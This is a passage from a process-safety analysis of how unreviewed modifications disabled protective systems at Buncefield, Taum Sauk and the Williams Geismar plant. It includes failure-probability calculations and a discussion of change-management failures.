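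The guidance differs on how to treat changes to old systems. Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* reports Summers's view that changes to an existing SIS must meet IEC 61511. Under the Norwegian guideline, changes must at least comply with the original design basis, and owners are advised to consider a new or upgraded specification after major events, such as replacing large modules or handling a fluid with very different properties. HSE's position is in between, accepting partial solutions where the full standard is not reasonably practicable. The difference matters because, as IEC observes, owners tend to change old systems piece by piece. Under the Norwegian minimum, a company could replace an entire shutdown system over twenty years, one sensor and one valve at a time, without any single change being large enough to prompt a review of the specification.

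## Buncefield, 2005: a new level switch treated as like for like

The exemption for replacement in kind works only if somebody checks that the new part meets the old specification. Nobody did this at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, when a contractor replaced a failed high-level switch on a petrol tank in July 2004. Everyone involved treated the job as like for like. Seventeen months later, the new switch failed to stop the tank overflowing.

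The Competent Authority (HSE and the Environment Agency acting jointly as regulator of major-hazard sites) published the fullest official account of the causes, *Buncefield*, in 2011, after the criminal trials. *Colour Quest Ltd & Ors v Total Downstream UK Plc & Ors* (Steel, 2009), the High Court judgment on the claims for damages, adds a more detailed timeline.

### The night at Tank 912

The tank belonged to Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd (HOSL), a joint venture of Total and Chevron. HOSL had a board but no employees, and Total's staff ran the site. On the evening of Saturday 10 December 2005, petrol began flowing into Tank 912 from a pipeline that others controlled from off site. The consignment was 8,400 cubic metres, but the tank had room for only 4,971 below its high-level alarm, so the night shift would have to divert the flow to another tank before morning.

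At 03:05 the gauge on Tank 912 stuck. The display froze at 12.188 metres while the level kept rising. The three alarms that should have warned the control room depended on the same gauge, so none of them sounded. The supervisors were used to filling tanks until an alarm went off. Their one screen could show only one tank fully at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows.

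The independent high-level switch was above the alarms, at 13.114 metres. It did not depend on the gauge, and it should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines. By Steel's timings, the level passed the upper two alarm settings, 12.630 and 12.730 metres, at about 03:29 and 03:34. At that rate it would have reached the switch shortly before 04:00. Petrol was spilling from the roof vents by 05:37 according to the Competent Authority, while Steel puts the start at 05:20. A working switch would have triggered more than an hour before either time, and the valves could have shut off the flow within minutes.

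At 05:53 the pipeline's controllers, who knew nothing of the overflow, raised the flow from about 550 to over 900 cubic metres an hour. A supervisor realised that a tank was leaking, but thought a different pipeline was feeding it and diverted that one. By then a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across had spread over the depot and the neighbouring car parks. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 06:01, which started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably set off the explosion.

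The Competent Authority estimates that over 250,000 litres had escaped. Steel's figure is 300 tonnes, or roughly 400,000 litres. Their different starting times explain most of the gap, since the recorded flow rates give about 270,000 litres from 05:37 and 420,000 litres from 05:20.

The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *The Buncefield Incident 11 December 2005* (2008) reports that 43 people were injured, none seriously. Nobody died, largely because it was six o'clock on a Sunday morning. The judge who sentenced the companies thought that on a working day the deaths might have numbered "in tens, or even hundreds", according to SHP Online's *£5.3m fine for Buncefield devastation*.

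### Weight, magnet, lever and padlock

Tank 912 had an internal deck that floated on the petrol. A weight hung from the level switch into the tank. When the deck rose far enough to lift the weight, a magnet in the switch's head also rose and operated a reed switch, a set of thin metal contacts in a sealed tube that move when a magnet comes close. The contacts set off the alarm and the shutdown.

Nobody wants to fill a tank to a dangerous level every month just to test its switch. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, therefore provided a lever that moved the magnet by hand. It had three positions:

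- **Horizontal** was the normal position. The magnet was free to rise when the deck lifted the weight.
- **Raised** was the test position. The magnet went up to the reed switch as if the tank were full, and the alarm should have sounded.
- **Lowered** was for testing the switch where a customer had installed it to detect a low level. On a high-level switch, this position held the magnet down. Internal stops then prevented it from rising, however high the petrol came.

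The lever's lowered position served no purpose on Tank 912, and a padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. Without the padlock, a technician could leave the lever down after a test, or it could drop later under its own weight and the pull of the hanging mechanism.

The contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, installed the switch without the padlock, although the shutdown depended on both the padlock and the magnet. The contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was there to stop tampering, which would have made it reasonable to leave off inside a fenced depot.

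### The manufacturer's redesign

The padlock mattered less on TAV's first switches with a built-in test device, which date from 1987. These had a small plate instead of a lever. In normal use the plate sat in a slot in the switch body. To run a test, the technician turned it 90 degrees to free it from the slot and then lifted it. Once the plate was back in the slot it was unlikely to come out by itself, so the padlock was an extra precaution.

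In 1996 TAV replaced the plate with a larger lever that was easier to reach. The new design had fewer parts and was simpler to make. It also had no slot, so only the padlock held the lever in its working position.

TAV carried out several studies, which confirmed that the modified switch still did what the old one had done. But it did not carry out a full failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how each part could fail or be misused and what would happen as a result. It would have been hard to do such an analysis without asking what would happen if the padlock were missing. TAV did instruct users to relock the lever after a test, but its instructions still described the padlock as a security feature and did not indicate that the switch might not work without it.

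The slot was not a complete safeguard either. HSE's checklist for users, *TAV 'Checkable' Level Switches*, warns that both designs can be inoperative if the plate or lever is left out of position. To accidentally disable the old switch, a technician had to leave the plate out of its slot, which is fairly easy to see, whereas forgetting the padlock was enough to disable the new one.

### The replacement of 2004

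The old switch on Tank 912 dated from the early 1980s and had no test device, so someone later added a pull cord on site. By March 2003 the cord had failed and staff were missing monthly tests. They repaired the cord, but by the first week of April 2004 they knew the switch was not working. The tank stayed in use for three months until Motherwell fitted the new switch. Tank 911, next to it, was in use without a working switch for at least nine months.

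HOSL's request was simply to replace the failed switches. There is no evidence that it gave Motherwell a specification or any original design data. Motherwell put together the order from its own records and from earlier purchases, some of them for other customers, and apparently did not check what was on the tank. TAV did not ask what the switch was for. The new switch differed from the old one in at least four ways:

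| | Old switch | New switch |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing element | Displacer, a large body that rising liquid partly supports | Small weight that the floating deck lifts |
| Test mechanism | Pull cord, added on site | Lever, with padlock |
| Contacts | Single-throw | Double-throw |
| Electrical protection | Intrinsically safe: too little energy to ignite vapour | Flameproof: the casing contains any ignition |

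The difference in contacts may have mattered most, although it looks the least important. A single-throw switch has one circuit, which is either open or closed. A double-throw switch connects a common wire to one of two others, and the installer chooses which to use. In the single-throw version that TAV intended for alarms, the magnet normally sat beside the reed switch and held the contacts closed. Moving the magnet away in either direction opened them and raised the alarm. If a lever had dropped on such a switch, the alarm would have gone off at once and someone would have investigated.

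In the double-throw version, the magnet normally sat below the reed switch, and only a rising magnet could set off the alarm. A dropped lever pulled the magnet further away, so the alarm did not sound. TAV had meant this version for jobs such as starting pumps and thought it inadvisable for alarms, but did not explain the difference in its published documents.

HSE (2006) at first warned only about double-throw switches. An amendment in HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010) extended the warning to some single-throw models, depending on how the magnet was arranged. So the danger came from the magnet's position, and a buyer who had insisted on single-throw contacts might still have received a switch that could fail silently.

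Nobody had produced a design specification against which to judge whether the new switch was a replacement in kind. Even a good specification might not have been enough, because the old switch had no lever, so its designers had no reason to require that the switch keep working with the lever down.

HOSL's safety report required a management-of-change exercise for replacing critical equipment, but the Competent Authority found that nobody considered one. In its view, a typical exercise would have weighed the pros and cons of the new switch and identified any changes needed to the procedures, including the test. Reviewing the procedures was more likely to have helped. The old test used a cord and the new one used a lever, so somebody would have had to write new steps, and TAV's instructions included relocking the lever. Copying that step into the procedure, and following it, would have kept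 the switch working even if nobody on the site understood why the step mattered.

### What the monthly test proved

HOSL's procedure called for a monthly test of the alarms and a yearly test of the shutdown. Staff started the shutdown test from one tank only. There is no record of a test straight after the switch was installed in July 2004. The first recorded pass was in the routine end-of-month test, which staff completed in August.

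Raising the lever showed that the magnet, the reed switch, the wiring and the alarm worked while someone held the lever up. It did not show whether the deck could lift the weight or where the lever would be afterwards. A switch that had been disabled for a month would pass, because the technician began the test by lifting the lever out of the disabling position. According to HSE, an unsecured switch could be inoperative even though it "gives the appearance of functioning normally when tested".

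The usual formula for PFDavg, λT/2, assumes that each test leaves the equipment in working order. Suppose instead that a fraction p of the tests leave it disabled until the next one. When p is small, the average becomes roughly:

PFDavg ≈ λT/2 + p

With monthly tests and the trip failure rate from the previous section, 0.0175 a year, the first term is 0.0007, which is in the SIL 3 band. If the technician leaves the lever down after one test in ten, the total is about 0.1, and the function barely reaches SIL 1. Weekly tests would not help, because they reduce only the first term. Nobody knows what p was at Buncefield, but the Competent Authority describes the switch as "frequently left in an inoperable state". Steel found that the lever was out of position on the night of the accident because nobody had padlocked it after a recent test.

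### Other changes that nobody reviewed

The investigators found another substitution in the same circuit. The isolators, which electrically separate the wiring at the tanks from the alarm panel, did not match the drawings. Someone had installed a newer type, which compromised the detection of broken wires and short circuits. Nobody could find a change-control record. As with the new switch, the mistake was to treat a newer component as equivalent to an older one, though the official account does not list this substitution among the causes.

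Wayne Vernon, a former HSE inspector who worked on the investigation, writes in IChemE's *Loss Prevention Bulletin* (2025) that the investigators were probably the first people in a decade or more to trace these circuits completely. One company had originally run the whole depot. After parts of it were sold, the sensor, logic and cables of a single circuit might have three different owners.

The depot's throughput had also grown fourfold since the late 1960s, and a good part of the increase came after the neighbouring Shell terminal closed in 2002. Supervisors had to move batches between tanks to find space, and sometimes let the level go past the highest gauge alarm. There is no evidence that anyone formally reviewed how these changes affected the control room or the overfill protection.

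Meanwhile the gauge on Tank 912 was failing. It stuck 14 times between 31 August, when the tank returned to service after maintenance, and 11 December, a rate of about 50 times a year. If only one in twenty had happened near the end of a fill and gone unnoticed, the switch would have faced two or three demands a year, compared with one every five or ten years for the trip in the previous section. The site was relying more on the switch just as the switch had become less dependable, and the fault log was too poor for managers to see either problem.

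The supervisors saw part of the problem. They brought a small alarm clock into the control room, partly to remind themselves when tanks were nearly full, and one of them asked for a back-up high-level switch. Macleod (2025), in *Buncefield*, calls the clock "a cry for help" and thinks staff suspected that the existing switches would not stop the flow. The official account supports only part of this. The supervisor wanted a second switch because the gauges were unreliable, which suggests too much faith in the switches.

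### Who could have caught it

TAV had the drawings and had made the change, so it was best placed to discover that the lever could disable the switch. HOSL and Total were best placed to know that the switch was the last automatic protection against an overflow. Motherwell dealt with both sides and should have asked each more questions. The Competent Authority criticises all three parties, and notes that Motherwell's staff were highly experienced even though the company was new.

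Vernon offers some evidence that users could set the switch up correctly. The switch on another tank run by the same operator had no padlock, but a different company's switches, on the other side of a chain-link fence, all had theirs. Vernon attributes this to safety culture, which is plausible, although a better informed installer would have produced the same result. Many users elsewhere had also left the padlock off until the warnings after Buncefield. TAV had sold the lever design for ten years, and Process Engineering's *Buncefield*, a trade magazine article from July 2006, reports that 108 companies had received HSE's alert by then. An operator who reviews only its own modifications will miss a change like this one, which was in the design of a purchased part.

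In June 2010 a jury convicted TAV and Motherwell of failing to protect people outside their own workforces, and HOSL of failing to take all measures necessary to prevent a major accident. Total had already pleaded guilty to safety and pollution offences, as had the British Pipeline Agency, which ran the neighbouring site. The fines totalled about £5.35 million, including £3.6 million for Total and £1.45 million for HOSL. TAV and Motherwell were fined only £1,000 each, but one was dormant and the other in liquidation, so these sums are a poor measure of blame. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Last Buncefield Defendant Found Guilty* (2010), the verdict against TAV covered October 2003 to December 2005, which includes the sale of the switch to Motherwell but not the redesign.

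After the accident, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal, into the position that disabled the switch on Tank 912, even if an installer misunderstands what the padlock is for. Germany's Commission for Plant Safety, which advises the federal government, went further and asked for overfill protection that either has a back-up or monitors itself, and that reveals its own faults quickly. Mark Hailwood, also writing in IChemE's bulletin, concludes that these criteria effectively rule out mechanical devices like the one at Buncefield in German petrol depots.

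## Taum Sauk, 2005: an emergency stop altered after it had been tested

The emergency stop at the Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri worked when the owner tested it in November 2004, whereas the new switch at Buncefield had its weakness from the day it arrived. Over the next ten months, people changed the stop's timing, logic and sensor height, mainly to keep it from stopping the pumps needlessly. Three days after the Buncefield explosion, the reservoir overflowed and its dam collapsed.

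### A reservoir without a spillway

The power company AmerenUE used Taum Sauk to store energy. At night two pumps lifted water to a reservoir on a flattened mountaintop, and by day the water ran back down through the same machines to generate electricity. The dam was a ring of loose rock with a ten-foot concrete wall on top. The fullest technical account is *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), which the three engineers wrote for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the agency that licenses hydroelectric dams in the United States.

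The reservoir had no spillway, so the only protection against an overflow was to stop the pumps in time. Rizzo, an engineering firm that AmerenUE hired after the accident, presumes a spillway was left out because only pumping and rain could fill the reservoir. One other pumped-storage reservoir of the mid-1960s, Cabin Creek in Colorado, also had no spillway. Its pumps once overfilled it, but the dam survived, which Hendron and colleagues attribute largely to clean, compacted rock and a gentler slope. Taum Sauk's slope was steep, its rock was loose and full of sand, and in normal operation the water stood six to eight feet up the wall.

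Two systems could stop the pumps. The level control used three pressure sensors hung in a plastic pipe near the bottom of the reservoir. A controller worked out the water level from their average reading and shut the pumps down gently, one after the other. In November 2004 it stopped the last pump when the water reached 1,596 feet above sea level. The backup was a pair of metal probes near the top of the wall. When water touched a probe, it completed an electrical circuit and the controllers tripped the pumps abruptly. A sudden stop strains the tunnel and machinery, so AmerenUE wanted it only in an emergency.

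AmerenUE had installed both systems in autumn 2004, when it drained the reservoir to fit a plastic liner. They shared a network of programmable controllers, and Siemens (2006), which examined the controls for AmerenUE's lawyers, found no hard-wired backup protection. Anyone with access to the program could therefore alter the emergency stop by editing a few lines.

Changing the instruments also raised the full water level by a foot, apparently without anyone deciding to raise it. The dam had settled since the 1960s, and a survey on 6 November 2004 found the lowest panel of the wall at 1,596.99 feet, two feet below its original height. The old gauge was fixed to the wall and had sunk about a foot with it, so when it showed 1,596 the water was at 1,595. The new sensors measured true elevation, but AmerenUE kept 1,596 as the full mark. This reduced the distance between the water and the lowest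 part of the wall from two feet to one.

### What the commissioning tests showed

AmerenUE tested the probes in three steps. Technicians first checked the circuits. Then they put the probes in water and checked at the power plant for the signal that stops the pumps. Once the reservoir was full, they dipped the probes into it and checked the signal and the alarm again. On 30 November the lower probe tripped one of the pumps in service, which showed that the function worked from the probe through to the pump.

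In these tests the technicians brought the probes to the water, so the tests would have passed with the probes at any height. This did no harm at the time, because the probes were at 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 feet. Even the upper one would get wet before the water reached the lowest panel, so the system that AmerenUE tested could have prevented an overflow.

But it was also bound to cause unnecessary trips, because the lower probe hung at exactly the height where the level control was supposed to stop the last pump. A small wave or a slight sensor error was enough to trip the pumps on an ordinary night.

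### Ten months of changes

The contractor who had programmed the controllers later told a state police sergeant that the probes had been tripping for no reason and preventing the reservoir from filling (Wiedemann, 2006, *Interview of Tony Zamberlan*). The contractor had explained to plant staff how to bypass the probes in the program, and more lasting changes followed.

The first change took effect on 1 December 2004 and required a probe to stay wet for 60 seconds before its signal counted. The staff investigation, FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), found no document explaining why 60 seconds was chosen. Ten seconds would have been enough to rule out waves, which would wet a probe for a few seconds at most. The delay was still a fairly mild change, because one pump raised the water by only about 0.8 inches a minute and two pumps by about 1.5.

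The second change was to the logic. Originally either probe could stop the pumps, but now both had to be wet. AmerenUE's chronology dates this to 15 February 2005, while the main text of the report by Hendron and colleagues puts it in December. The contractor first changed another pair of probes, near the bottom of the reservoir, which stopped the generators when the water was too low and had also been causing false trips. The contractor then changed the upper pair to match, although a missed trip was far more dangerous at the top of the reservoir than at the bottom.

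The contractor said the plant's managers reviewed and approved every change to the program, but FERC's staff found almost no record of the reasoning behind the changes. They also found no formal procedure for testing changes; whoever made a change decided how much to test it.

The third change was to the height of the probes:

| Record | Lower probe (feet) | Upper probe (feet) | Upper probe compared with lowest panel |
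|---|---|---|---|
| Field notes, November 2004 | 1,596.0 | 1,596.2 | 0.8 feet below |
| Drawing, 10 December 2004 | 1,596.7 | 1,596.9 | 0.1 feet below |
| Inspection, 30 September 2005 | 1,597.4 | 1,597.7 | 0.7 feet above |

Because both probes were required, the water had to reach the upper one to trigger a stop. On the drawing, that probe is about an inch below the lowest panel. During the delay before the pumps stopped, one pump would raise the water another 0.8 inches, and two would send it over the panel.

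The probes may never have hung at those heights, since the tape marks on their cables matched only the first and last rows. Nobody has established who raised them, or when. In an email of 2 December 2004, the contractor mentioned going to the reservoir to pull the probes up to 1,596.5 feet, but later told the police they had no memory of touching the probes.

The best evidence of the motive is an October 2005 email in which an engineer recalled choosing the levels so that "normal wave action wouldn't cause nuisance trips". The Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse* gave a harsher account from a newly released report: employees had in effect disabled the alarms to keep the plant running at full capacity. AmerenUE denied that financial pressure had led anyone to compromise safety. Avoiding nuisance trips and keeping the plant at full capacity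 are closer motives than they sound, since every needless trip left the reservoir less than full. Rizzo points out that AmerenUE could have kept the water away from the probes by lowering the normal stopping level instead, but the reservoir would then have stored less water.

In its final position, the upper probe was higher than the tops of 33 wall panels. Its height probably looked reasonable where it hung, because the top of the wall there was at an elevation of 1,598 feet, four inches above the probe. The contractor told the police that the installers had worked from old drawings, and conceded that settlement could have made the settings wrong. AmerenUE had surveyed the lowest panel only days before the reservoir went back into service, but whoever moved the probes seems not to have received the figure.

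The last change was a typing error made on 16 September 2005, when someone editing the program for Pump 2 left two letters out of a variable's name. The program then read the ordinary level reading instead of the probes' signal. From that day the probes could not stop Pump 2 at all.

### Either probe, or both

Engineers call a rule for combining several sensors "voting". Its effect on reliability is easy to calculate if the sensors fail independently. Suppose each probe has one hidden failure in 50 years and is tested yearly. Then λT is 0.02, and a single probe has a PFDavg of 0.01.

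If either probe can stop the pumps, the protection is lost only when both have failed. At time t after a test, the chance of this is about (λt)². The average of t² over the interval is T²/3, so:

PFDavg (either) ≈ (λT)²/3 = 0.0004/3 ≈ 0.00013

If both probes have to respond, one failure is enough to lose the protection. The chance that at least one has failed by time t is about 2λt, which averages out at:

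PFDavg (both) ≈ λT = 0.02

The change in logic made this part of the system 150 times more likely to fail when needed than before, and twice as likely to fail as a single probe. Its performance dropped from the SIL 3 band to SIL 1.

The first figure is too optimistic, because some events disable both probes together. At Taum Sauk they hung in the same pipe and shared a reference probe. Let β be the share of failures that affect both at once, and suppose it is 10%:

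PFDavg (either) ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2 ≈ 0.0001 + 0.0010 = 0.0011

Nearly all of this comes from the shared failures. The figure for requiring both probes falls only from 0.02 to 0.019, so requiring both now makes the system about 17 times worse, rather than 150 times.

The new logic did make false trips less likely. If each probe gave one false signal a year, the original logic would trip the pumps about twice a year, and the new logic would do so only when two false signals coincided. A third probe would have allowed a better compromise. If any two of the three could stop the pumps, one false signal would not trip them and one failed probe would not prevent a stop. PFDavg would then be about (λT)², or 0.0004, rising to 0.0013 with the same allowance for shared failures.

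The program had a partial safeguard. If one of the controllers stopped communicating, a single wet probe was enough to trigger the emergency stop. But this helped only with faults the system could detect.

None of these formulas covers the height of the probes. After the accident, investigators tested the probes and relays in muddy water, with ice on the probes, and at different temperatures and voltages, and the equipment worked every time. Even if its failure rate had been zero, water would have poured over the lowest panel before reaching either probe.

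### Warnings in the autumn

On 25 September 2005, the remains of Hurricane Rita blew waves over the wall, but the probes gave no signal. An internal email compared the scene to Niagara Falls. The water cut gullies up to a foot deep at the foot of the wall, which took 79 tons of gravel to repair.

Two days later, on a calm morning, the plant superintendent and a colleague climbed onto their vehicle to look over the wall. The instruments showed 1,596 feet, but the water was within four inches of the top. One of the three pressure sensors differed from the others by a foot, so they took it out of the average. They then added 0.4 feet to the reading from the other two. This correction would have been sensible if the error had been constant.

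In early October staff discovered that the plastic pipe holding the water-level sensors had bowed sideways. The designers had not wanted to drive bolts through the new liner, so they had attached the pipe to two steel cables, and some of the fittings had come loose. The sensors hung on cables of fixed length from the top of the wall, so any bend in the pipe pulled them upwards. A sensor that has moved up has less water above it and gives too low a reading. The more the pipe bent, the higher the pumps would fill the reservoir before the level control stopped them.

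On 7 October AmerenUE lowered the stopping level for the last pump from 1,596 to 1,594 feet. Staff designed stronger supports and had the materials by 23 November, but they could not schedule the diver, and the repair was postponed until spring. In the meantime they checked the level by eye only once a week.

The engineer sent the email about nuisance trips the same day, giving the probes' positions as seven and four inches below the top of the wall. The engineer added that if the water had been four inches from the top on 27 September, the lower probe should have been wet. It had stayed dry because the wall was about a foot higher at the probes than at its lowest point, which one measurement at each place would have shown. The engineer offered to lower the probes, but nobody did.

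The new stopping level of 1,594 feet was just under three feet below the top of the lowest panel, so it left room for a sensor error of almost three feet. By the morning of 13 December the error was larger. A separate pressure gauge in the power plant, which had agreed closely with the reservoir sensors the previous winter, showed 1,595.9 feet when they showed 1,591.7. The gauge was less precise than the sensors, but that could hardly explain a gap of 4.2 feet. The reservoir avoided overflowing that morning only because the pumps had stopped more than two feet short of the new limit.

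### The night of 13 December

The plant had no staff at night. Operators at another AmerenUE power station ran it remotely, without cameras. Pump 1 started at 22:33 and Pump 2 at 23:13. At about 23:20, with both pumps running, the reported level fell by a foot and a half and took about 20 minutes to recover. More fittings had probably come loose. The controllers recorded the reading but had no alarm for a level that fell while the pumps were filling the reservoir.

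The level control stopped Pump 2 at 04:42. Pump 1 kept running, and Hendron and colleagues estimate that water began to spill over the lowest panel at about 05:07. At 05:15 an operator stopped Pump 1 at the dispatcher's request. The display showed 1,593.7 feet, just below the automatic stop level, and there had been no alarm.

The dam gave way at about the same moment. The reservoir emptied within 25 minutes through a gap more than 650 feet wide, and the flood ran through a state park. Nobody died, but Courthouse News' *Missouri Blames AmerenUE For Reservoir Collapse* reports that the flood washed away the park caretaker's home and injured the family of five.

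### Causes and latent faults

Five things were wrong with the controls that night, but they did not contribute equally:

| Fault | Part in the breach |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensors read about four feet low | Cause: the level control did not stop Pump 1 |
| Probes hung above the lowest panel | Cause: the backup could not act before an overflow |
| Both probes had to be wet | Probably contributed |
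| Probes had to be wet for 60 seconds | Little or none |
| Probes could not stop Pump 2 | None |

Rizzo thinks the release would probably not have happened if the probes had stayed at their original heights. The probes would have stopped Pump 1 even with the delay and the new logic, because the upper probe would have been wet for more than ten minutes before the water reached the lowest panel.

The effect of the logic change is harder to judge. FERC's staff put the highest water level at about 1,597.7 feet, which is above the lower probe. With the original logic and a short delay, that probe would have stopped Pump 1 some four minutes earlier. By then, water would already have been flowing about five inches deep over the lowest panel, but it would only just have reached the top of the wall where the dam broke. Ameren, the parent company, summarised modelling by Rizzo in which the dam began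 to fail 10 to 13 minutes after the overflow started, so stopping the pump four minutes earlier might have mattered. Other estimates of the highest level are as low as 1,597.4 feet, which would mean the lower probe barely got wet.

The typing error had no effect because Pump 2 was already off. Hendron and colleagues say twice that the pump stopped automatically and once that it was stopped manually. The plant's data archive and the operators' log, which Siemens drew on, both show an automatic stop. FERC's staff agree that the pump was off before water reached the probes.

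The error was harmless only because the menu where operators chose which pump stopped first was set to Pump 2 that night. If it had been set to Pump 1, Pump 2 would have been the last one running, and the probes could not have stopped it at any height. The fault had been in the program for 89 days. Repeating the commissioning test, with both probes in water for a minute and someone watching the stop signal for each pump, would have revealed it.

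OSHA's process safety rule covers hazardous chemicals, so it did not apply to a water reservoir. FERC had authority over the dam. Before the liner was installed, FERC told AmerenUE that it regarded the work as maintenance, but that any change in operation needed its authorisation. AmerenUE sent FERC the drawing with the intermediate probe heights in December 2004. AmerenUE did not tell FERC about the September overflow, the broken supports or the adjusted readings, and FERC's investigators discovered them only after the breach.

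AmerenUE later acknowledged a poor understanding of the reservoir's design basis and poor communication between its engineers and operators. It paid FERC a $10 million fine and set up a dam safety group that reviews designs and can shut a plant down.

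## Williams Geismar, 2013: added valves that cut off overpressure protection

The changes at Taum Sauk left almost no record of any review. At the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, staff and contractors had six chances to review one modification between 2001 and 2011. They identified the hazard twice, but it killed two people in 2013. CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) reconstructs how this happened.

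### One relief valve for three vessels

The plant makes ethylene and propylene, raw materials for plastics. One of its distillation columns separates propylene from propane and gets its heat from two reboilers. Each reboiler is a steel cylinder, or shell, about 18 feet long and five feet across, with 3,020 tubes inside. Hot water flows through the tubes and boils the propane around them.

In the original 1967 design, both reboilers ran all the time, and open pipes joined their shells to the column, so the relief valve on top of the column protected all three vessels from overpressure. But the water carried tar that slowly fouled the tubes, and staff had to shut down the column to clean them. Williams worked out that one reboiler was enough. In 2001 it fitted block valves, which shut off a pipe completely, on both the propane and the water sides, so that staff could clean one reboiler while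 the other ran. The clean one then stayed on standby with its valves closed, typically for a couple of years.

The standby reboiler had no path to the relief valve while its propane valves were closed. The modification had changed the pipework leading to the relief valve but not the relief valve itself, so a test of its opening pressure would have found nothing wrong.

Liquid propane was a hazard because it expands a great deal when it warms. A cubic foot of the plant's mixture weighs 30.89 pounds at 77°F but only 20.22 pounds at 187°F, the temperature of the hot water. The ratio of these weights is 65.5%, so a closed shell that is 65.5% full of liquid at 77°F will be completely full at 187°F. If it holds more liquid than that, it fills before reaching 187°F, and further heating raises the pressure steeply. The CSB calculated that a shell full from the start could in theory reach about 5,000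 pounds per square inch (psi). The reboiler shells were rated for 300 psi and had been tested at 450 psi.

### Two forms from early 2001

Williams installed the valves during a shutdown that lasted from 4 January to 20 February 2001. The pre-startup safety review took place on 1 February. The change review should have come before the installation, but it began on 2 March, ten days after the shutdown ended, and managers approved it on 6 April. By then the plant had been running with the new valves for more than six weeks. A reviewer who found a hazard in March would have had to argue for modifying or stopping a plant that seemed to be running well.

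Six departments reviewed the change by answering "yes", "no" or "n/a" to the questions on a checklist. The plant usually passed a folder from desk to desk, and each reviewer read it alone, often without leaving the office. The pre-startup review was a form with 21 questions. The table paraphrases the questions that mattered most. A "car seal" is a device that locks a valve open or closed so that nobody can move it without authorization.

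| Review | Question | Answer | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Must the valves be car sealed open? | No | Closing them cut the reboiler off from the relief valve |
| Change | Are existing operating procedures adequate? | Yes | No procedure covered switching these reboilers |
| Change | Is a process hazard analysis needed? | No | The valves had created a serious new hazard |
| Change | Does the equipment meet all codes? | Yes, or n/a | The codes required overpressure protection |
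| Pre-startup | Is a hazard analysis complete? | Blank | Nobody had done one for the change |
| Pre-startup | Are procedures in place for modified equipment? | Yes | They were not |
| Pre-startup | Are relief valves lined up and block valves sealed open? | Blank | They were not |

The CSB concluded that the change reviewers had concentrated on matters specific to the new valves, such as how to inspect them and which records to update, and had not considered how the valves affected the rest of the process. The only kind of overpressure protection on the checklist was a car seal, so nothing prompted the reviewers to consider giving each reboiler its own relief valve.

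Managers approved the pre-startup form even though some answers were blank and others were wrong. The blanks should have been easier to catch. Spotting a wrong answer takes some engineering knowledge, but anyone who glanced at the form could have seen that nobody had confirmed the path to the relief valve.

### Found in 2006, closed in 2010

Williams also carried out a PHA of this part of the plant in 2001. The team considered what would happen if someone closed the reboilers' propane valves when they should be open, and expected only a minor process upset. It noticed that the new valves were missing from the plant's drawings and recommended updating the drawings.

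The 2006 team recognised that the reboilers might lack adequate overpressure relief. It recommended that Williams consider locking open at least one valve on each, so that the relief valve on the column could protect them. The tracking system listed this recommendation as complete in January 2010, but Williams had sealed open only the outlet valve of the running reboiler. That reboiler was less likely to be shut in than the other, because it needed its valves open to work.

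The recommendation was partly to blame. The outside contractor who led the 2006 study believed that both reboilers ran at the same time, so all the valves would have been open anyway. Sealing open the valves on a standby reboiler would have left it full of propane for years, which is unusual, and whoever carried out the work may have thought the recommendation could not mean that. Some staff probably also thought the standby reboiler was out of service and so did not need protection. The CSB points out that a recommendation to put a relief valve on each reboiler would have been much harder to carry out wrongly.

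Adding the car seal was itself a change that required a change review and a pre-startup review. Williams did neither, and the CSB thinks key operations staff probably did not know the reviews were required. In a pre-startup review, someone would have looked at the valves.

In 2008, Williams hired an engineering firm to check that the plant's relief valves were big enough. The firm's engineer also examined the route to the valves and warned that the reboilers had no protection if heat from the water side made the liquid expand. The engineer emailed a Williams project engineer and suggested either sealing the block valves open or adding relief devices. Williams did not open a new action item because it expected the 2006 recommendation to deal with the problem. This was reasonable as long as somebody carried out that recommendation properly, but it meant that the response to both warnings now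 depended on a single entry in the tracking system.

By the next PHA, in 2011, that entry had been marked complete. The team accepted this without going to look at the valves and listed the car seals on both reboilers as existing safeguards. It recognised that a rupture would be severe but rated one as "improbable", although a heat exchanger at a Goodyear plant in Houston had burst in much the same way in 2008. The team's only recommendation on this point was to add the seals to the drawing.

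In May 2012 the employee who maintained the drawings checked the list of car seals, found that it called for a seal only on the reboiler in service, emailed the coordinator of the safety programme and added a note to the drawing. Williams therefore had written evidence, 13 months before the explosion, that the 2011 study was wrong. But the recommendation had been to update the drawing, so the coordinator recorded it as complete.

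### The morning of 13 June

Reboiler B had been on standby since maintenance in February 2012, reportedly filled with nitrogen and with one closed valve on each side. Over the next 16 months, liquid propane got in through a leak, a valve opened by mistake, or some other route. Large valves of this type often leak slightly. The shell had no pressure gauge, so nobody could see the pressure rise from the nitrogen's initial 50 psi or so to at least 124 psi.

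On the morning of 13 June 2013, the plant manager noted that the water flow through Reboiler A had been falling for a day. An operations supervisor whom Williams often relied on for such problems went out to investigate. The supervisor told colleagues that Reboiler A might be fouled and that they might need to switch reboilers. The supervisor then tried to see the operations manager, who was not available, and went back to the unit. At 8:33 the water flow jumped, probably because the supervisor had opened the water valves on Reboiler B. The CSB could not establish why the supervisor would have opened them. The propane valves on Reboiler B were still closed.

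The shell burst about three minutes later, at a pressure between 674 and 1,212 psi. The CSB considered whether boiling propane could have burst it without the liquid filling the shell, but at the water's temperature the vapour would have reached only 496 psi. The escaping propane ignited in a fireball. An operator died at the scene and the supervisor died the next day. Another 167 people reported injuries, including 164 contractors, many of them on site for an expansion project. The plant did not restart until January 2015.

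### Procedures and the order of safeguards

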